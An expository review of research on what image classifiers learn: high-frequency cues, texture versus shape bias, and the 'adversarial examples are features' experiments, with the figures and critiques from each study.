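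### Detail that people hardly see

Networks can get useful information from detail that people barely notice. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. Photographs with only the lowest frequencies looked like blobs of colour, yet the networks classified more than 30% of them correctly among 1,000 categories. Photographs with only high frequencies had content that was nearly invisible until amplified, and accuracy on them was about 50%. Such fine detail is a surface regularity in the sense used here, because a blur can remove it without changing the object, but it is still evidence about the label.

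Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found CIFAR-10 images for which this detail determined a network's classification. They split each image into low frequencies (within a radius of 12) and high frequencies (outside it). In eight examples, an 18-layer residual network correctly classified both the full image and its faint high-frequency part, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. They selected these examples, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

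They also trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of the images and tested them on the original images. Accuracy was 75.2% after low-frequency training and 10.0%, the rate expected from guessing, after high-frequency training. A difference in the test images helps explain why the second figure is so far below the 50% on ImageNet. The ImageNet test images were filtered too, whereas the full CIFAR-10 images contained strong low-frequency patterns that the network had never seen.

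The 75.2% is harder to reconcile with Jo and Bengio, whose network reached 93.65% on original images after training with a slightly stricter filter. Their training procedure differed in that they normalised the contrast and added mirrored and shifted copies of the images. Their networks were far more accurate than those of Wang, Wu and colleagues even on unfiltered images. The apparent drop in accuracy from losing high frequencies therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

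Wang, Wu and colleagues derived a conflict between accuracy and robustness from these cases. If a person gives an image and its blurred version the same label but a network gives them different labels, the network must be wrong about one of them. When the perturbation budget is large enough to turn the original into the blurred version, the network therefore cannot be both accurate and robust on that image. The argument is valid, but it applies only to such images and to budgets that large. It also depends on people not needing the high frequencies. In a test on object detection, removing them lowered the score from 35.6 to 27.5, and some of the missed objects were so small that the blur might have hidden them from a person too.

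Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations against an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so a blur would remove only part of them. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed as a defence because an attacker can find errors at lower frequencies instead.

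Wang, Wu and colleagues measured how much a network gains from being less sensitive to fine detail. They smoothed the small grids of weights in its first layer by mixing each weight with its neighbours. At the strongest setting, accuracy under a repeated gradient attack with ε = 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training gave 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on unaltered images, so it must do much more than smooth the first layer.

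### Projecting texture out of the answer

Researchers who know which cues are superficial can try to stop a network from using them. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, did this for texture with a method called HEX. They added a component to the network that counts how often each pair of grey levels occurs in neighbouring pixels. These counts describe the grain of an image but not where its parts are. When they trained the component on a mixture of four digit collections, its output identified the collection 73.8% of the time but the digit only 16.1% of the time, compared with 25% and 10% by guessing.

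HEX then removes from the network's scores whatever the texture scores can predict:

F_L = F_A − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ F_A

F_A is a table of class scores for a batch of images, computed from the image and its texture together, and F_G is the same table computed from texture alone. The subtracted term is the least-squares linear prediction of F_A from F_G. The remainder, F_L, is orthogonal to the texture scores. Training lowers the loss on F_L, so the network can't reduce its loss by using a cue that is linearly predictable from texture.

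They tested HEX on MNIST digits in three versions, unfiltered and with each of Jo and Bengio's two filters. The network trained on two versions and was tested on the third. In the harder arrangement, the digits 0–4 had one version in training and the digits 5–9 the other, so the filtering helped to predict the label. HEX had a clear advantage in this arrangement when the test digits were randomly filtered. In other cases, the network did as well or better without the projection or without the texture component. The data are also a poor test of whether networks learn concepts, because Jo and Bengio had rejected filtered MNIST digits as hard for people to recognise.

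A stronger test used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Each network was trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. HEX raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 70.2%. The largest gain was on cartoons, from 63.1% to 69.7%.

Removing a cue can also lower accuracy when the cue is still useful. With photographs of office objects, HEX raised accuracy from 11.2% to 14.7% when the test backgrounds differed from those in training. When the backgrounds were similar, accuracy fell from 40.5% to 34.3% in one arrangement and from 40.0% to 37.8% in the other. The user must decide in advance which cues will stop working, and the network doesn't learn this from the data.

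### Filtering tests on newer networks

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, extended the search for frequency cues to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. For each category, they looked for a "frequency shortcut", a set of about 5% of the frequencies that was enough for a network to recognise it. They tried random groups of frequencies, kept those with the lowest loss, and divided these into ever smaller pieces. They found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers.

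The most extreme case was "window screen". An 18-layer residual network recognised 66% of the unfiltered photographs of window screens, but 94% after a filter removed all but the chosen frequencies. The 94% covers only pictures of window screens, so it can't by itself rule out that the filter creates a mesh-like pattern in any image, which the network would then call a window screen.

Networks did better on categories with these shortcuts than on other categories when noise, blur or weather effects left most of the texture intact, but worse when the images showed paintings, cartoons or toys. Under the fast gradient sign attack, networks were more robust on categories with shortcuts, and the network with the most shortcuts, a transformer with convolutional layers, was the most robust of the four. This counts against the second half of Jo and Bengio's hypothesis, that adversarial perturbations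 work by destroying surface regularities. A coarse texture can be a surface regularity and still survive a small perturbation. But the comparison doesn't show that shortcuts cause robustness, since categories with a distinctive texture may simply be easier.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the image frequencies a network relies on most depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Even so, adversarial training pushes networks towards low frequencies. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports this effect in the first layer of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that in models that take both an image and a text prompt, the wording of the prompt can change which image frequencies the model uses.

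Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, supplied some of the human measurements missing from the 2017 experiment. They used a benchmark in which people had seen distorted photographs for 200 milliseconds and sorted them into 16 broad categories. They gave a large CLIP transformer the same images with added blur, which the people had not seen. The blur lowered the transformer's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. This loss is much smaller than the 18 points on CIFAR-10, but the categories were broader and the filter was different.

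The blur also made the transformer's mistakes more like human ones, and its answers followed shape more than texture. Wolff and colleagues measured the similarity of mistakes by error consistency, which is 1 when two observers always err on the same images and 0 when they do so only as often as chance predicts. Error consistency between the transformer and people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, while between people it was 0.43. The best blur roughly matched the loss of fine detail in human vision at such short viewing times, which suggests that without the blur, the network had been using detail the people could not see.

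Some of the gain may have arisen simply because the blur brought the network's accuracy closer to people's, and error consistency can reach its maximum only when the two are about equal. The match with human vision also holds only for brief glimpses. People can use finer detail when they have more time, and Wolff and colleagues did not test whether the same blur would still help then.

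## The cat with elephant skin: texture or shape

A frequency filter can't cleanly separate an object's texture from its shape, because both contain coarse and fine detail. A zebra's stripes can remain visible after a strong blur, and a sharp outline needs high frequencies. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) instead combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and recorded whether each answer matched the shape or the texture.

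One of their networks was ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers trained on ImageNet. It gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4% for a close-up of elephant skin, and gave "tabby cat" 71.1% for a photograph of a cat. For the cat with elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and none of its three most probable labels was a kind of cat.

### Making the conflict images

Style transfer, the technique that combines the two pictures, itself uses a convolutional network. It changes the pixels of an image in small gradient steps until the network's activations come close to two targets. To keep the shape, the activations in a deep layer must resemble those for the cat photograph position by position. To copy the texture, they must have nearly the same Gram matrix as those for the elephant skin:

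G_ij = Σₚ a_i(p) · a_j(p)

Here a_i(p) is the strength of the response to pattern i at position p. Each entry of the matrix measures how strongly two patterns occur together. The entry is a sum over all positions, so moving the patterns around together doesn't change it. The matrix can therefore record that the skin has grey wrinkles, but not where they are.

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories of familiar things, such as cats, elephants, trucks, clocks and knives. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. For many manufactured objects, the "texture" was many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so that a later error could not come from an unrecognisable original. They combined these pictures into 1,280 images and excluded from the analysis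 those whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second (the paper gives both 200 and 300 milliseconds), followed by a burst of noise that limited further visual processing. They then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and stated that no answer was right or wrong.

The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

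shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 100 conflict images. It gives the shape's category for 15, the texture's category for 45 and some other category for 40. Its shape bias is 15/(15 + 45) = 25%. A network with 3 shape answers, 9 texture answers and 88 others has the same shape bias, although it identifies the shape or texture far less often.

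People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Another ten people, told to ignore shape and choose the texture's category, still showed a substantial shape bias.

The difference depended partly on how the images combined shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks' preference for texture was weaker when they filled plain silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. They considered these images harder to interpret because a filled silhouette separates shape and texture less clearly. They also noted that many of the style-transfer images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

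### Training on repainted photographs

Networks might prefer texture because texture alone is enough to classify the training images. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, using a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the test images. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps most outlines, but its textures no longer help predict the label.

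They confirmed this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet placed the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When both networks were trained and tested on stylised photographs, the BagNet scored 10.0% and an unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. Small patches therefore contain enough information to classify much of ImageNet, but not the stylised version.

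Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so its architecture had not forced it to prefer texture. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both stylised images and ordinary photographs gave 74.6%, and further training on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the original network's accuracy.

The table shows these networks' error scores (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs.

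| Training images | Gaussian noise | Out-of-focus blur | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 71.2 | 88.8 | 77.3 |
| Both | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary | 75.9 | 71.7 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to shape, which stays relatively stable under noise that easily distorts local texture. The noise scores fit this explanation, but the blur scores do not. A blurred cat still has the outline of a cat, yet the network trained only on stylised images did much worse on blur than the ordinary one, and no better on average. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that it had come to rely on sharp edges, which are abundant in the paintings, and if so, it used a narrower cue to shape than people do.

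### Where the preference for texture comes from

A network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a similar bias toward texture, so the cause was not specific to ImageNet. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) examined the architecture, the training task and the way engineers alter photographs during training.

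They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, so both cues come from the same alphabet. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with less data and training time.

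Hermann and colleagues found that data augmentation, which alters training images to create variety, had the largest influence. A standard method cuts a random rectangle from each photograph, covering as little as 8% of it, and enlarges it to full size. Such a crop may show a patch of fur without the animal's outline. When they cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in three other networks.

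Altering the appearance of the training images helped too. Gaussian noise alone raised the shape bias to 30.7%, more than any other single alteration tested. The table shows the effect of adding changes one after another and gives the shape and texture answers as shares of all conflict images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
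| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network relied more on shape than texture, even though it had not trained on any paintings. It also recognised more hand-drawn sketches (30.5%, compared with 22.4%). But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five percentage points, which suggests that the texture it had stopped using was often useful.

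The training task and architecture had smaller effects. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to produce similar representations for altered copies of a photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. Training with labels on the same kinds of altered photographs gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the task. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation used in transformers, lowered the shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%.

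Networks that prefer texture can still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to their activations. The classifier identified the shape of 77.9% of the conflict images and the texture of 65.6% from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It identified 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures from the corresponding layer of ResNet-50. Guessing would give 6.25%. Accuracy for shape fell in later layers. The networks therefore contained much shape information that had little influence on their answers.

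### Shape bias or varied training

Stylised training makes texture unreliable, but it also gives the network far more varied images. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects using edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that a program traces from photographs. Edge maps keep the contours and remove the texture without adding variety of style.

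The researchers trained 18-layer residual networks on 20 ImageNet categories. Except in the first row of the table, each network trained first on the images named in its row, then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. Answers are out of 100 conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from them. The last column gives the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
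|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues measured shape bias by counting shape answers. By that measure, the edge-map network had a stronger shape bias than the network trained on stylised photographs, but it was about 16 points less accurate on corrupted images. They concluded that varied styles cause the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

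The ratio Geirhos and colleagues used reverses the order of these two networks, giving 94% for stylised photographs and 75% for edge maps, so this comparison no longer supports the conclusion. Other results still support it, so the conclusion holds on either measure. Edge maps raised the ratio from 22% to 75% while accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly, and the blended images gave the best accuracy with a ratio of only 63%. Mummadi and colleagues also extended the findings to 200 categories and other architectures.

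The average obscures a small advantage that the edge-map network had on noisy images. On speckle noise, which changes bright pixels more than dark ones, the edge-map network scored 67.8%, compared with 61.3% for the ordinary network. But it did worse than the ordinary network on images with frost or coarse pixels.

A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks already have features that work in noise. Mummadi and colleagues kept the ordinary network's convolutional weights fixed and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift its activations between layers. Retraining these on speckle noise raised accuracy on the same kind of noise from 61.3% to 82.7%, and retraining them on stylised images doubled the number of shape answers. The network seems to have given useful features too little weight, which agrees with the shape information that Hermann and colleagues read from frozen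 networks.

### Preferring a cue and relying on it

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenged the conflict test itself. The test forces a network to choose between two contradictory cues and records which one it follows. This doesn't measure reliance, which is how much accuracy the network loses when a cue is missing.

A network can follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still recognize objects without texture. Suppose the correct category gets 3 points from shape and 4 from texture, and no other category gets more than 2. In a conflict image, the texture's category always beats the shape's by 4 to 3, so the shape bias is 0%. In an ordinary photograph with its texture removed, the correct category still wins with 3 points.

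Burgert and colleagues also found three faults in the conflict images and the human test. The transferred texture carries colours and pieces of outline with it. It usually covers the background as well as the object, which adds evidence for the texture's category. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged shape answers.

Their alternative was to weaken one cue at a time:

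- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up the parts of an object as well.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar value and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to grey.

Twenty people and 12 networks classified 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and either chose a written category name or pressed a "not clear" button. The table shows accuracy after each change to the photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network.

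| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
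| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about four fifths of its accuracy when images lost much of their texture, but little more than a quarter after the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training, with more varied images and stronger regularisation, more than doubled the share of accuracy ResNet-50 kept after the fine shuffle, but EfficientNet with modern training still kept only 24.0%. The CLIP transformer's results were closest to people's.

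This result is compatible with the success of BagNets. A 6 by 6 grid divides an image into pieces about 37 pixels wide, and a BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches placed the correct label in its top five for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs. Small pieces therefore contain enough information for a network trained to use only them, but an ordinary ResNet-50 also depends on how the pieces fit together.

However, the figures for shape and texture aren't directly comparable, because the alterations were not equally strong. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, with nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the loss after shuffling may also come from the artificial lines between pieces. In a control experiment with an 8 by 8 grid, drawing similar lines on an intact photograph reduced the basic ResNet-50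 to 54.0%, compared with 6.9% after a full shuffle. The lines also disturb shape a little, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of losing shape.

The scoring also made the networks look less like people, because a network's answer counted as correct only if the category's probability exceeded one half. When Burgert and colleagues took the most probable category as the answer instead, ConvNeXtV2's score after the fine shuffle rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the human 76.3%. The basic ResNet-50 still reached only 36.1%, so it differs from people under either scoring rule.

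Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely without affecting the others. They add that some pretrained networks may have seen similar alterations during training, and that brief exposures and 16 categories do not represent everyday human vision.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

The same tests gave different results for other kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images, all with the same basic augmentation. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the accuracy on the original images, which let them compare collections with different numbers of categories.

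For ordinary photographs, breaking up local shape reduced accuracy the most. Across the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average category kept 24% of its accuracy after the fine shuffle and 62% after the texture filter. The filter reduced accuracy more here than with 16 broad categories, perhaps because coat details help distinguish dog breeds. Shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. Zebra, spider's web and stone wall were among those that depended unusually little on local shape.

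Medical networks generally depended more on colour, which is often informative in images of skin or stained tissue. The exception was the chest X-ray collection, whose images are already grey. Networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those in the other two fields, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. Starting these networks from ImageNet weights made them less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, by up to 20%. The architecture was the same throughout, so the training images must strongly influence which cues a network uses.

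These results also make it harder to separate surface regularities from concepts. Texture is a surface regularity when an elephant's skin covers a cat. But in a satellite image, the repeating pattern may be most of what makes a place a field, so a network that ignored it would lose part of the concept.

### Shape bias in newer networks

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured how well the original conflict images work as a test. When any ImageNet category could be the answer, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. When only the test's categories were allowed, the averages were 20% and 30%. The corresponding shape biases are about 16% and 40%, so the score depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows.

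People also agreed less about texture (0.29) than about shape (0.73), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, from 6,000 clearer images, on which people's agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. It scores the two cues separately, so a network can't appear more sensitive to shape just because it has become worse at texture. The convolutional networks were still better at texture, recognising 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes, but the textures and shapes came from different categories, which may not have been equally difficult.

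Training with language appears to make networks rely more on shape. On a small set of conflict images, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language followed shape considerably more. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that in models that answer questions about images, the preference depends on the language component and the wording of the prompt as well as the vision component, and that a prompt can steer some models towards either texture or shape.

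Training a network to generate images may have a similar effect. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that generative models favoured shape much more than traditional convolutional networks did, although the preference varied considerably between objects.

A network can have a high shape bias without recognising whole objects. It can answer "cat" because of the ears alone, and the conflict test would count this as a shape answer. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured how well 86 networks used the overall arrangement of an object's parts. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor shape bias fully explained the differences between the networks.

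### Texture and the effect of noise

Stylised training made networks more robust to random noise, but the experiments do not establish that using shape more was the reason. Hermann and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images can itself raise shape bias. Noise training appears to make networks depend less on fine detail, so shape bias and robustness to noise could rise together without either causing the other. The edge-map network gained about six points on speckle noise, which is better evidence that shape itself helps because its training included no noise or painted styles, but the gain is small.

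The connection with adversarial perturbations is weaker still. These studies tested robustness to random noise, blur and similar corruptions, not to adversarial attacks. The faint noise on the panda left its outline and visible fur intact, so a network that recognised fur as a person does would still have had good evidence for "panda". If learned cues explain the network's error, they must include patterns much less visible than elephant skin.

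## Mislabelled images that still teach

The noise on the panda could have exploited a flaw in one particular network, or it could have contained a pattern that really does tend to accompany gibbons, though people don't notice it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the second possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by training a new network on perturbed images labelled with the wrong class. If perturbations contain real evidence about the wrong class, the new network should learn something true about that class from them.

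### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. For two classes with the labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature points to the correct class on average. A feature is robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has changed each image in the most damaging way:

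E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here S is again the set of allowed perturbations. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this second test.

For a feature that measures the strength of one fixed pattern of pixels, the difference depends on how much that strength varies in the data. Let s be its standard deviation. An adversary with an L2 budget of ε can change the strength by at most ε, and therefore the scaled feature by ε/s. The average under attack falls from ρ to

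ρ − ε/s

Suppose ε = 0.5 and two patterns are equally good evidence before the attack, both with ρ = 0.4. The first has s = 5, so its average under attack is 0.3 and it is robust. The second is fainter, with s = 0.5, so the adversary can push its average down to −0.6, and it then points to the wrong class.

The definition of a non-robust feature also covers cases that Ilyas and colleagues did not intend. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built a non-robust feature by adding a useless but easily changed pattern to a robust feature. The sum predicts the label only because of its robust part. The definition doesn't exclude such mixtures, so the training experiment has to rule them out.

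### Training on wrong labels

On CIFAR-10, the experiment had five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and change the image in 100 small gradient steps that raise the network's confidence in that class. Keep the L2 norm of the whole change within 0.5.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images alone.
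5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The largest allowed change, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 2.3 of the 255 steps between black and white. A person therefore sees an ordinary cat with the label "deer".

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In random relabelling, they drew the target at random for each image, so the visible object was almost no help in predicting the new label. In fixed relabelling, they used the next class in the list, so all cats were labelled "deer" and all dogs "frog". The new network scored 63.3% after random relabelling and 43.7% after fixed relabelling, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

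Fixed relabelling is the harder test, because the visible object predicts the training label perfectly but predicts the wrong label at test time. A network that relied on the visible object would call cats "deer" and get almost every clean image wrong. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the clean images and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. Goh's mixed features cannot explain this, because a small perturbation reverses only their useless part and leaves their useful part attached to the wrong label.

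On a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% after random relabelling and 64.4% after fixed relabelling. These figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories. A network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% if the test images were spread evenly over the categories.

The CIFAR-10 result has held up in a replication. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) obtained 62.0% accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, and obtained 55% and 44%.

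### Where the information came from

Some of the accuracy after random relabelling comes from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with them, but the attack then shifts the feature slightly towards the value that matches each image's new label. A new network can learn this weak correlation and use it on clean images, where the feature is a full +1 or −1.

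Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features contribute by training a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on clean images after training on the randomly relabelled set, so robust features can account for a substantial part of the accuracy in that case. It scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the set with fixed relabelling. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in the fixed case.

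Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on non-robust features. With random relabelling, the new network's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 25.2%. With fixed relabelling, it fell from 43.7% to 5.8%, and the network gave the shifted label for 65.5% of the clean images, such as "deer" for cats. This is what one would expect if the perturbations contained little evidence about the target class.

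Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbation. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it scored 63.1%, then relabelled the training images with its answers and kept only the 18,768 it had got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace described this as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. It worked even when the training images were unrelated to the task. A network trained on pictures of clothes, with labels from a digit classifier, recognised 91.04% of MNIST digits.

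In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that features pass from one network to the other but argued that they must be useful, or the second network would fail on clean images. For example, if the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as a frog, and the second network will learn the same association.

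The two experiments also differ in how information passed from the first network to the second. Wallace's labels came from the first network's answers, so they contained information about what it had learned. Ilyas and colleagues chose their labels at random or by a fixed rule, without using the network's answers. Anything the second network learned about the target classes must therefore have come from the changes to the pixels.

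### Why faint patterns receive large weights

Ilyas and colleagues used a simple model to explain why ordinary training uses non-robust features. Two classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and a pattern has the average strength +μ in one class and −μ in the other. If the patterns vary independently, the best classifier gives each one a weight of

μ / σ²

where σ² is the pattern's variance within a class. Suppose a strong pattern has μ = 1 and σ² = 1, while a faint one has μ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01. Their weights are 1 and 10. In a typical image of the first class, both add 1 to the score, so they are equally good evidence.

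If an adversary lowers the strong pattern by 0.2, its contribution falls from 1 to 0.8. Lowering the faint pattern by the same amount takes its contribution from 1 to −1. Giving the faint pattern so much weight is still statistically sound, because any other weight would lower the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

The relabelling experiment indicates that at least some of the patterns in the perturbations carry information about new images. This changes the interpretation of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. They attributed the tilt in deep networks to overfitting, but perturbations that result from overfitting should not help a new network classify unseen images. The patterns are still surface regularities, since changing them doesn't turn a cat into something else, but they hold across the whole image collection rather than by accident in the training set.

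### A training set with mostly robust features

If non-robust features make networks fragile, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another image at random and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the layer before the output. They then gave the changed image the original's label. The new image should match the original in the features the robust network uses, while its other features come from a random image and are unrelated to the label.

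As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network, which produced a non-robust dataset. They then trained new networks on both sets without adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, unaltered and under attacks with two L2 budgets.

| Training | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
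| Robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The training method was the same in the first three rows, so the images alone must account for the rise from 4.49% to 48.20%. But the network trained on the robust dataset was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the gap was wider in later tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Accuracy after training on the robust dataset was only about 12%.

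Crawford and colleagues found a likely reason. They used an adversarially trained network to build a robust dataset, then trained a new network on it. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, the new network scored 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the original. Most successful attacks on the new network appeared to use non-robust features, which the dataset was supposed to exclude. When they built a second dataset from the new network's activations, the images looked much like those built from an ordinary network's. Matching a robust network's activations therefore reduces the non-robust features in the images but does not remove them, and a network trained on those images in the ordinary way can learn them again.

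### Transfer between networks

Non-robust features would explain transfer if separately trained networks learn the same ones from the data.

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the set with fixed relabelling. The designs that then scored highest on clean images were also the ones most often fooled by perturbations made for the original ResNet-50. Five designs are a small sample, and they may differ in other ways, but the explanation predicted this relationship in advance. It also predicts that perturbations fooling only one network will teach a new network little or nothing.

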